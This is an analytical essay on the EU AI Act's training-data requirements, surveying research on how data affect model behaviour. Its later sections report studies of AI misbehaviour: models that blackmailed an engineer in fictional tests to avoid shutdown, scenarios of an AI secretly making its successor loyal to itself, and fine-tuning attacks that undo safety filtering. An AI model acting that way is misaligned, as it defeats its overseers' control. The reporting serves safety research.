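*Article 15*, again in the European Commission's edition, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also protect against attacks, including data poisoning, in which someone inserts examples to make a model malfunction.

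Good data at launch cannot by itself meet the requirement that a system perform consistently. The system may encounter distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it receives in use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new X-ray machine, which may change how the images look. A system can also cause a shift. If the bank hires the people its ranking system recommends and the provider retrains the system on those hires, early mistakes can become training data for the next version. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

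### Is data quality a proxy in the Act?

Formally, the data requirement is one duty among several. Articles 9, 10 and 15 all apply, and a provider cannot make up for failing one by doing well on another. A hiring system with excellent data does not comply if its remaining risks are unacceptable. Nor does a system that passes its tests comply if the provider ignored an obvious bias in the training data.

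Some of Article 10 has little to do with how a model behaves. For example, the duty to consider why data was originally collected protects people who sent their CVs to a bank to get a job, whether or not a model trained on those CVs works. Requirements on test data are not a proxy either, since they only support the performance evidence that Article 9 requires.

The Act's requirements on training data are the part that resembles a proxy. Officials could come to rely on them more than the text suggests, because the Act's standards for performance are open-ended. The provider picks the metrics and thresholds, and "appropriate" accuracy has no fixed meaning. Most providers also assess their own compliance, since biometric systems are the only sensitive use on the Act's list that currently involves outside assessors before sale. An official who later investigates the hiring system may find it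 easier to establish that the records contain hardly any applicants over 55 than to decide whether the system's error rate was appropriate. If investigations concentrate on the questions that are easiest to settle, officials will in effect be judging systems' behaviour by their data.

The EU's legislators took a different approach when they wanted to prevent a particular output. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The reasons for the amendment list data cleaning as one possible safeguard, along with training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Adequate safeguards must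 demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that had removed every nude image from its training data would still be in breach if users could easily produce the banned images and it had no other adequate safeguard.

This works because people can describe the forbidden output fairly precisely. "Unfair ranking of applicants" is much harder to define, and employers might reasonably disagree about what it means. That difficulty may explain Article 10 better than any belief that data reveal behaviour. Legislators could agree that a hiring system should not learn from biased records, even though they could not agree on exactly what it should do with each applicant.

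### The Digital Omnibus

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the quality criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10 unchanged but postponed when they apply. For systems with listed uses, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components and other systems covered by product law, the date is now 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, Article 10 therefore does not yet bind anyone, and nobody can know how authorities or courts will interpret its qualifiers.

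There is also an exemption for existing products. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Parliament and Council do not say in their reasons whether retraining on new data is a significant change in design. If data take the place of a specification, there is a good case that it can be.

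For some products, other laws may apply instead. The Omnibus moves machinery into the same category as cars and aircraft and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where providers may skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because existing product law protects people at least as well.

The new Article 4a replaces the deleted paragraph 5. To find out whether the hiring system marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the provider needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. But ethnicity, like health and religion, is among the "special categories" of personal data that EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats paragraph 5 as a response to this conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law.

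Article 4a lets the provider use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must secure the data, keep them from all other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The old provision gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige any of them to look for bias. Providers can already use the permission to prepare for Article 10.

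The safeguards make assurance harder. If the provider deletes the ethnicity records and never lets anyone else see them, an outside assessor will struggle to repeat the analysis and may have to rely on the provider's written account.

### The missing standards

Article 10 has to be turned into technical specifications before an engineer can apply it, and the EU usually does this through harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing EN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and EN 18283, on the management of bias. Both are still drafts, so providers cannot yet rely on them for this presumption.

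The delay was a main reason for moving the dates. Parliament and Council wrote that delays in finishing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

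Much of what Article 10 requires in practice will depend on these documents. A standard might prescribe a method for measuring whether data are "sufficiently representative", or it might only require the provider to choose a method and write down its reasons. Two assessors using a prescribed method could reach the same verdict on the same dataset, but if the provider chooses the method, a pass will depend mostly on the provider's judgement.

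### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more weight to performance. American law on medical devices has no equivalent of Article 10. For a new kind of device, the manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For many others, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

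The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labelled their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the test data independent of the development data. It also calls for a study of the finished device's performance, with estimates of uncertainty and separate results for relevant groups of patients, so good training data alone would not be enough. The description of the data largely helps reviewers judge whether the performance results will hold for American patients. The guidance also warns that manufacturers may confuse reviewers if they call the examples used to tune a model "validation data", because in device law "validation" means confirming that a device fulfils its intended use.

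The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies more heavily on data. Its March 2024 concept paper describes "learning assurance", which covers all the planned steps developers take to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component should perform at a specified level, generalise to new inputs and tolerate disturbances. Developers define the operating domain in detail and show that their data are complete and representative for that domain. They then train and verify the model, install it on the equipment that will run it, and verify it again. Someone independent also has to check that the developers managed the data properly.

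This resembles the approach of AMLAS and comes from the same tradition as the aircraft software standard that Banks and Ashmore adapted. How developers build a component matters particularly in aviation because the most serious failures in a large airliner must be so rare, around one in a billion flight hours, that no test programme could confirm the rate directly. Even so, EASA treats data management as one part of learning assurance, and a model must still pass verification however good its data are.

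EASA's concept paper is guidance, and Article 10 does not apply directly to aircraft. But the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when it makes aviation rules, and the Omnibus extended this duty to parts of aviation law that the original Act did not cover.

### What companies find hard

Two studies from the University of Amsterdam show that companies are far from being able to demonstrate the quality of their data. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on teams that build machine-learning products. Recruitment began in November 2024. Asked about data-quality problems, 43% reported missing critical values, 41% a lack of documentation, 37% privacy issues, 33% incorrect values and 30% biased data.

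Respondents could choose several reasons for dealing with data problems, and the most common, chosen by 68%, was the effect on the model's measured performance. This motive should help with requirements that improve the score, such as removing wrong labels, but it gives a team less reason to record where the data came from or to correct a bias against a group too small to affect the average.

Teams that worked on fair representation were also more likely to report biased data as a problem (the correlation was 0.58). Wang and colleagues think it more likely that teams adopt such measures where bias is most visible or hardest to remove than that the measures are useless. The correlation still gives an assessor reason not to assume that a company with a bias procedure has less biased data than one without.

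Respondents who worked with legal colleagues were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of personal-data rules, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. These questions concerned privacy law. To encourage honest answers, the survey's questions about data problems never mentioned compliance obligations. Its percentages therefore describe general difficulties with data, and difficulties with Article 10 have to be inferred from them. The respondents were recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and nearly 30% worked for organisations with more than a thousand employees. Smaller companies may well find compliance harder.

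*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with fourteen practitioners, including four legal and compliance staff at audit companies, between April and December 2025. Most of the fourteen knew the privacy rules well, but their knowledge of the AI Act was much patchier. The interviewers described three hypothetical situations: a model that works badly for one group, a promising dataset of uncertain origin, and an approaching audit.

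Several interviewees said that models often do well on average but much worse for particular groups. Fixing this could require new data or redesigned inputs, and few teams had a clear criterion for when the fix was good enough. One engineer described wanting to fix a model while "the business still wants the model live". Nobody reported having a unified set of tools for evaluating bias that would satisfy Article 10, and teams commonly wrote their own scripts.

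Many said they would refuse to use the dataset of uncertain origin until someone had established how its owner collected the data. But a machine-learning engineer at a large retailer admitted that his team might try it anyway to see whether it helped.

The audit caused the most trouble. Data typically pass through several teams, each with its own tools and records. A data scientist at a bank said he would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct the history of a single dataset. He spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report explaining the technical work in plain language. An engineer said his team documented where its data came from only when something went wrong. Responsibility was often unclear too. At one company, the data team believed the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, while the lawyers believed the data team was in charge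 of the procedures.

Fourteen people recruited through contacts and events cannot show how common these problems are, and the researchers had no access to the companies' systems to check what they heard. But the accounts are consistent with the survey's finding on documentation. Article 10 presupposes that a provider knows what is in its datasets and where they came from. If a team reconstructs that history just before an audit, the file may describe the data people remember using rather than the data the model was trained on. The data may also change after the audit. A compliance specialist said that once the lawyers had approved the initial design, some teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review.

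## Which data properties are known to change behaviour?

Article 10 of the AI Act contains no figures, so a provider that finds wrong labels on 5% of its records cannot tell from the text how much they will harm the model's performance. Researchers have measured the effects of several kinds of defect, usually by changing one property of the training data, keeping the rest of the training the same, and comparing the resulting models. When companies keep their data private, researchers can only compare a system's error rates for different groups of people and infer the cause.

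### Who appears in the data

The best-known evidence about representation is also indirect. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and by skin type on a scale from dermatology. Each program classified at least 87% of the faces correctly. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it ranged from 20.8% (Microsoft) to 34.7% (IBM).

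Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The companies had not published what they trained on, so these figures do not prove that unbalanced training data caused the errors, though people often cite them as proof. A skewed benchmark mainly explains why the companies could have missed the problem. It is also weak evidence about the cause, since developers who measure their progress on such collections have probably trained on similar ones.

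The companies' response gives some further evidence. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three had updated their programs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, focusing on skin tone, gender and age, but it had also improved the classifier, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the data. The companies also knew which test they had failed, and some of the improvement may be specific to photographs like those in the test.

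In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The rate at which an algorithm wrongly matched two different people often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. With good-quality photographs, it was generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low rates for East Asian faces. These developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, which fits the idea that representation in the training data affects error rates, but NIST did not investigate causes. NIST has continued to test new algorithms, and the 2019 figures describe only that generation.

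These audits are not controlled experiments, but they found the same pattern in programs from several companies and in two different tasks. SMIRK's autoencoder similarly rejected the construction worker who was absent from its training images. Under-representation is a good explanation for a gap between groups, but the audits do not show how many faces from each group would close it.

### Errors and gaps in tables of records

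Researchers can control the data much more tightly when they work with tables of records, such as loan applications. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) damaged nine real datasets in steps, usually of 10%. They trained fifteen standard algorithms on the damaged data and repeated each setting five times with different random choices. Five of the algorithms were classifiers, which assign records to categories. Their datasets covered 1,000 German loans, 1,473 answers to an Indonesian survey about contraception, and about 7,000 customers of a telephone company, some of whom had cancelled their contracts.

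The table shows how classifiers performed when only the training data were damaged. Budach and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a category or wrongly assigns records to it.

| Defect in the training data | Typical effect | Notable exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | With up to 20% wrong, most algorithms lost no more than 10% in F1 | Neural networks and support vector machines varied widely between runs |
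| Missing values | No significant loss below 40% missing | A support vector machine failed badly on the telephone data once more than half the values were missing |
| Wrong input values | Small loss at first, then a steeper one | A neural network lost more than 10% on the loan data after slight damage |
| Exact duplicates | Almost none | A neural network did worse on the loan data with 5% damage |
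| Several names for the same thing ("New York", "NYC") | Small | Some algorithms declined clearly once half the values had a second name |
| Imbalance between categories | Small until the imbalance was severe | The point of decline differed between datasets |

Models that predict a number were more fragile. When Budach and colleagues removed values from data on house prices, film ratings and used cars, every algorithm got much worse. Random errors in the recorded car prices badly damaged decision trees and random forests (collections of trees), but hardly affected linear models. A linear model fits one overall trend, so errors that are as often too high as too low mostly cancel out. A data requirement that allowed 20% wrong values would therefore be lenient for decision trees and strict for linear models on the same dataset.

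The experiments also point to a problem with requiring complete data. Missing values did the most harm when they appeared only in use, in models trained on complete records. They did less harm when the training data also had gaps. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from a research trial, in which nurses filled in every field, and then uses it in an emergency department where half the fields are blank. The trial data would pass almost any check for completeness and still be a poor choice. It would be more useful to require that the training data have the same kinds of gaps as the data in use. This matters in practice because missing critical values were the most common problem in Wang and colleagues' survey of European practitioners.

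Budach and colleagues inserted defects at random, one type at a time, but real defects are seldom random or isolated. For example, people with low incomes may be the most likely to leave the income field blank, so missing values would carry information and affect that group most. The F1 scores are also averages over the predicted categories, and a model could keep a good average while getting much worse for applicants over 55. However, the ranking of defects does not depend entirely on artificial damage. Budach and colleagues describe earlier work on a benchmark called CleanML, whose creators cleaned data instead of polluting them. They also found that fixing wrong labels and missing values was more likely to improve classifiers than removing duplicates or unifying names.

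The journal version, *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to 19 algorithms. Tabular foundation models, a newer method, have already learned general patterns from many tables. Users give them the relevant records as context for each prediction instead of training a new model. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) tested such a model on imperfect data in *Out in the Wild* and found that cleaning this context can help, especially when the errors are in categories such as job titles. A requirement that covered only training data would miss errors in the context, although they directly affect the prediction.

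### When most of the labels are wrong

Some models can learn from data that would fail any ordinary accuracy check. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to read handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 copies with labels chosen at random, and the networks still read more than 90% of new digits correctly.

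Each image of a 3 has one correct label and 100 random ones, of which about ten will also be "3". The label "3" therefore appears about 11 times in 101, and each of the nine other digits about 10 times. The correct label is still the most common, and a network with enough examples can detect the difference.

More generally, suppose there are K categories, a share p of the labels is correct, and the errors are spread evenly over the other categories. The correct label is the most common one if

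p > (1 − p) / (K − 1), which simplifies to p > 1/K.

Budach and colleagues found the same threshold by experiment. Once the share of correct labels in the training data fell to one divided by the number of categories, every classifier did worse than a program that guessed according to how common each category was.

This tolerance has two conditions. First, developers need a lot of data. Rolnick and colleagues had to enlarge the dataset as they diluted the correct labels, so a lender with a thousand records could not rely on the same effect. Second, the correct label must still be the most common one for each kind of input. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 road images show construction workers, and that annotators labelled 400 of these workers as traffic cones. If every other label is right, the dataset is 99.6% accurate, but a model trained on it will probably learn to treat construction workers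 as cones. These errors would probably do far more harm than the random errors in the digit experiment, which were far more numerous.

An overall limit on label errors is therefore a weak requirement, because it would reject some datasets that produce good models and accept this dangerous one. A limit for each group and each important condition would be better, but it would take more work, because someone has to check enough labels in every group to estimate its error rate.

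### Removing a subject from a language model's training

Large language models learn from hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web, and nobody can say what share of that text is "correct". Developers can more easily control which subjects it covers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the relevant text from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) would keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They used biology related to biological weapons as their example, and measured the model's knowledge of it with harmless public questions.

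O'Brien and colleagues first used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. They then trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

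The test could not measure the effect at first, because always choosing the longest of the four possible answers was right 46% of the time. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

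The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. An attacker who has a copy of a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The main rival method scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not chosen for biology content, disabled that method but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

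Filtering failed when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another thousand questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A company that connects a filtered model to a search engine may therefore give it back access to much of the information that filtering removed. Adding the rival method stopped models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when models were both fine-tuned and given the text.

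O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on false documents about the subject, expecting this to make correct knowledge harder to recover. The documents did not help much, and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. Removing text had the expected effect, but a reviewer who read the false documents would probably have misjudged their effect.

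### Text about how AI systems behave

A model's behaviour depends on its tendencies as well as its knowledge. For example, a model that is able to deceive its users may or may not tend to do so. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) examined whether pretraining text about AI systems, including science fiction and safety research, affects such tendencies. They compared the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with three others of the same size. For one, they removed most discussion of AI from the training data. For the other two, they kept the web text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly.

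They tested each model on 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning contrary to what the system's developers and users intend. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

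| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the held-back questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because the increase was only six points and disappeared on the held-back questions. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a result of 51% may mean that the model had no preference rather than a learned preference for bad conduct.

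Before releasing a model, companies apply post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model whose training data included text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Ranking those two by their pretraining data, or even by their results before post-training, would have put them in the wrong order.

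The timing of the good examples made a fairly small difference. Without the instruction, the misaligned share after post-training was 15.2% when the examples were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, and 13.2% when they were added throughout. Adding the examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points, with larger losses on some tests.

These effects are large for such a small change to the data, but the tests were simple. Each scenario had a single step and two options, so the tests measured which action a model picks in a hypothetical case. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones. Each training run was expensive, and the team could not repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow from fine-tuning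 on narrow data.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Many developers filter insults and hate speech out of their pretraining text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this filtering by training small language models on different mixtures of ordinary and toxic text. Before any correction, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output. But toxicity also formed a more distinct pattern in their internal activity, which made it easier to suppress. After correction, these models offered a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on clean text.

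O'Brien and colleagues discuss this result alongside a study by Maini and colleagues, who also trained models on text with harmful content filtered out. After safety training, the filtered models in both studies were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models themselves and found that filtering did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

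They suggest a way to reconcile this with their own success. Detailed scientific facts appear in only a few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot learn the facts. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn such behaviour from many sources. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour before later training can teach it to avoid that behaviour. This is still a hypothesis. It fits the reversal in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where the model with added stories of bad AI improved more in post-training, but it does not explain why removing most discussion of AI also helped there.

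### Examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

Post-training data raise a similar question about what an example teaches. In earlier tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour from its own models.

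Anthropic's existing safety data came largely from conversations. This was sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat, but not once a model could use tools and act on its own. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that researchers ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model. The rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and levelled off early, which suggests that more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

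The researchers then trained Claude on examples in which it resisted temptations similar to those in the test. They concluded that the reasons given in the examples mattered more than the actions. An example that explained why blackmail would be wrong improved behaviour more than one that only showed the model refusing to blackmail. This is a company's account of its own models, and the measurements come from fictional dilemmas, so the size of the advantage in real use is uncertain. Tice and colleagues' results are compatible with this conclusion, because their documents about well-behaved AI also explained why the system had rejected the alternative. However, they did not test the same documents without the explanations.

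The finding is a problem for anyone writing a data requirement, because two datasets could contain the same situations and correct actions, and so score the same on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, yet produce models that behave differently. A requirement could call for explanations, but a developer could satisfy it by simply attaching a stock sentence to every example, and no one has measured whether that would work.

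### Links strong enough for a requirement

Removing specific hazardous knowledge from the training data is the best candidate for a data-quality requirement among the interventions on language models. The effect was large and lasting, the filter took little compute, and an assessor with access to the data could rerun it. Such a requirement would support only the narrow claim that the model has not learned certain facts, and it would be worth little for a system that can look them up.

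Requirements to represent the people and conditions a system will meet also have good support, from the audits of face analysis and the experiments with missing values. These requirements can specify which groups and which kinds of gaps the data should include, but not yet how many examples are enough, because that depends on the model and the task. A fixed number would be a guess unless developers had tested similar systems with more and fewer examples. A fixed limit on label errors has the same problem. Most classifiers tolerated 20% in small tables, but allowing that many would be reckless for a pedestrian detector if the errors all concerned children.

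Rules about the moral character of pretraining text are premature. Removing discussion of AI helped in one set of experiments, but removing toxic text backfired in others. Adding good examples is more promising, but a regulator would need to see this result repeated on larger models and in tests where the model carries out its choices.

Almost all of this knowledge came from testing trained models. Buolamwini and Gebru discovered the gap in face analysis without seeing any company's training data, and Budach and colleagues found their thresholds by training thousands of models and scoring each one. A data requirement based on such results is reliable only to the extent that the new system resembles the models tested. The experiments also don't measure how many badly behaved systems have data that would pass the requirement, which is the figure an assessor would most like to have.

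## Why can a system fail when its data pass every check?

Nobody has counted the systems that behave badly even though their data would satisfy an assessor, but researchers have examined enough of them to show how these failures happen. Most of the well-documented cases are medical models that classify an image or give a patient a risk score. Some models relied on a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer. Others were trained on data that did not determine how they would behave in new conditions, or on labels that accurately recorded the wrong quantity.

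### A model that reads the scanner

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest scans, 500 from people with a lung disease and 500 from healthy people. The labels are all correct, and both groups include men and women of every age. However, the ill patients all went to a clinic, and the healthy people all went to a screening centre that used a different make of scanner. The two makes of scanner leave slightly different background textures in the images.

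The rule "ill if the scan came from the clinic's machine" is right for all 1,000 scans, including any 200 that the developer holds back as test data. But if a hospital owns both machines and scans half of its 500 ill patients and half of its 500 healthy patients on each, the rule is right for only 250 patients in each group. Its accuracy there is 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss.

In general, let a be the share of ill people scanned on the clinic's make of machine, and b the share of healthy people scanned on it. If the two groups are the same size, the rule's accuracy is

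(a + 1 − b) / 2

which is 100% when a = 1 and b = 0, and 50% whenever a and b are equal. A rule that examined the lungs and was right 90% of the time in both places would be far more useful, but it would score worse on the developer's data. Training only reduces errors on the examples, so nothing in the process favours the lungs.

Researchers call the scanner rule a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that shortcuts underlie many failures of modern neural networks. They point to related problems in education and in research on animals. A pupil who memorises old exam papers may pass without understanding the subject.

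### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports something similar in real X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

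Zech and colleagues scored models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen ill patient as more likely to be ill than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but only 0.733 on those from NIH alone and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone. The two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, so a model could raise its combined score a lot by telling them apart, but this is no help within one hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861. Another network they trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

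The pneumonia model scored 0.815 on the Indiana images, but a buyer there who relied on the developers' test would have expected 0.931. The drop is clearer evidence that the test overstated the model's performance in Indiana than that pooling the data made a worse detector. Models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone scored even lower in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756), although only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to rank the three models reliably.

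To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. When the rates were 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, it scored higher on its own test but not in Indiana. The experiment is good evidence that unequal rates can create a shortcut, although it simulated screening with stored images and the team could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

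Covid-19 gave developers a strong reason to build datasets quickly, and the ill and healthy patients in them often came from different places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts, but models trained on such a dataset had the same problem. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanning procedures, traces left by particular machines, demographic imbalances and hospital routines as continuing sources of shortcuts.

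### Fifty models from one dataset

A shortcut like the scanner rule is a fault that anyone could, in principle, find in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, underspecification, in which the same data and method can produce many models that do equally well on held-back examples but behave differently elsewhere.

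They illustrate this with an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on a disease, and D the number of days for which people stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Case counts from the first weeks fit both versions equally well, however accurate the counts are. But the standard equations imply that about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5% in the second.

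With neural networks, which of these versions training produces may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the parameters' starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, then gave them stress tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. They did the same with language models and with a larger image model, for which they also varied how they set the starting values. The table gives either averages with standard deviations (SD) or ranges.

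| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct (SD 0.1 points) | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct (SD 2.4 points) |
| The same, with a larger model | 30 | 86.2% correct (SD 0.1 points) | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct (SD 1.9 points) |
| Judging whether sentences are similar | 100 | Correlation with human judgements: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
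| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same kind of correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

On the pixelated photographs, most of the failure was common to all fifty models, and average accuracy fell by far more than the models differed from one another. Two language models with the same training data and almost the same accuracy could differ greatly in how strongly they linked jobs to gender, and accuracy hardly predicted which model had the stronger link.

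Medical models varied too. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. In ten models for skin conditions, accuracy for some skin types depended on the random seed. A model might therefore pass an audit by skin type, like Buolamwini and Gebru's of face analysis, even if another that differs only in its seed would fail. D'Amour and colleagues treat the skin result as exploratory, because chance could explain much of the variation.

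They also studied models that predict kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The models performed similarly on ordinary test records. When the team shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random seeds changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. Simple linear models had a similar problem. Among 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, built from largely interchangeable genetic markers, performance on British patients did little to predict performance on others.

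Any check on the training data must produce the same result for all fifty image classifiers, so an assessor has to test the classifiers themselves to decide which to approve.

### How much does the seed matter?

Later work partly limits and partly supports this finding. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times, with different random seeds, to classify small photographs. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best models exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the models that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images.

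This result applies when the test images resemble the training images. Jordan found that the seed could make a real difference when the images differ or when training is unstable. D'Amour and colleagues had already found that the differences between their classifiers were consistent with chance on ordinary photographs, but too large to be explained by chance on photographs of objects in unusual settings. A developer can therefore ignore the seed if the system will be used only in familiar conditions, but this is hard to guarantee in a hospital or on a road.

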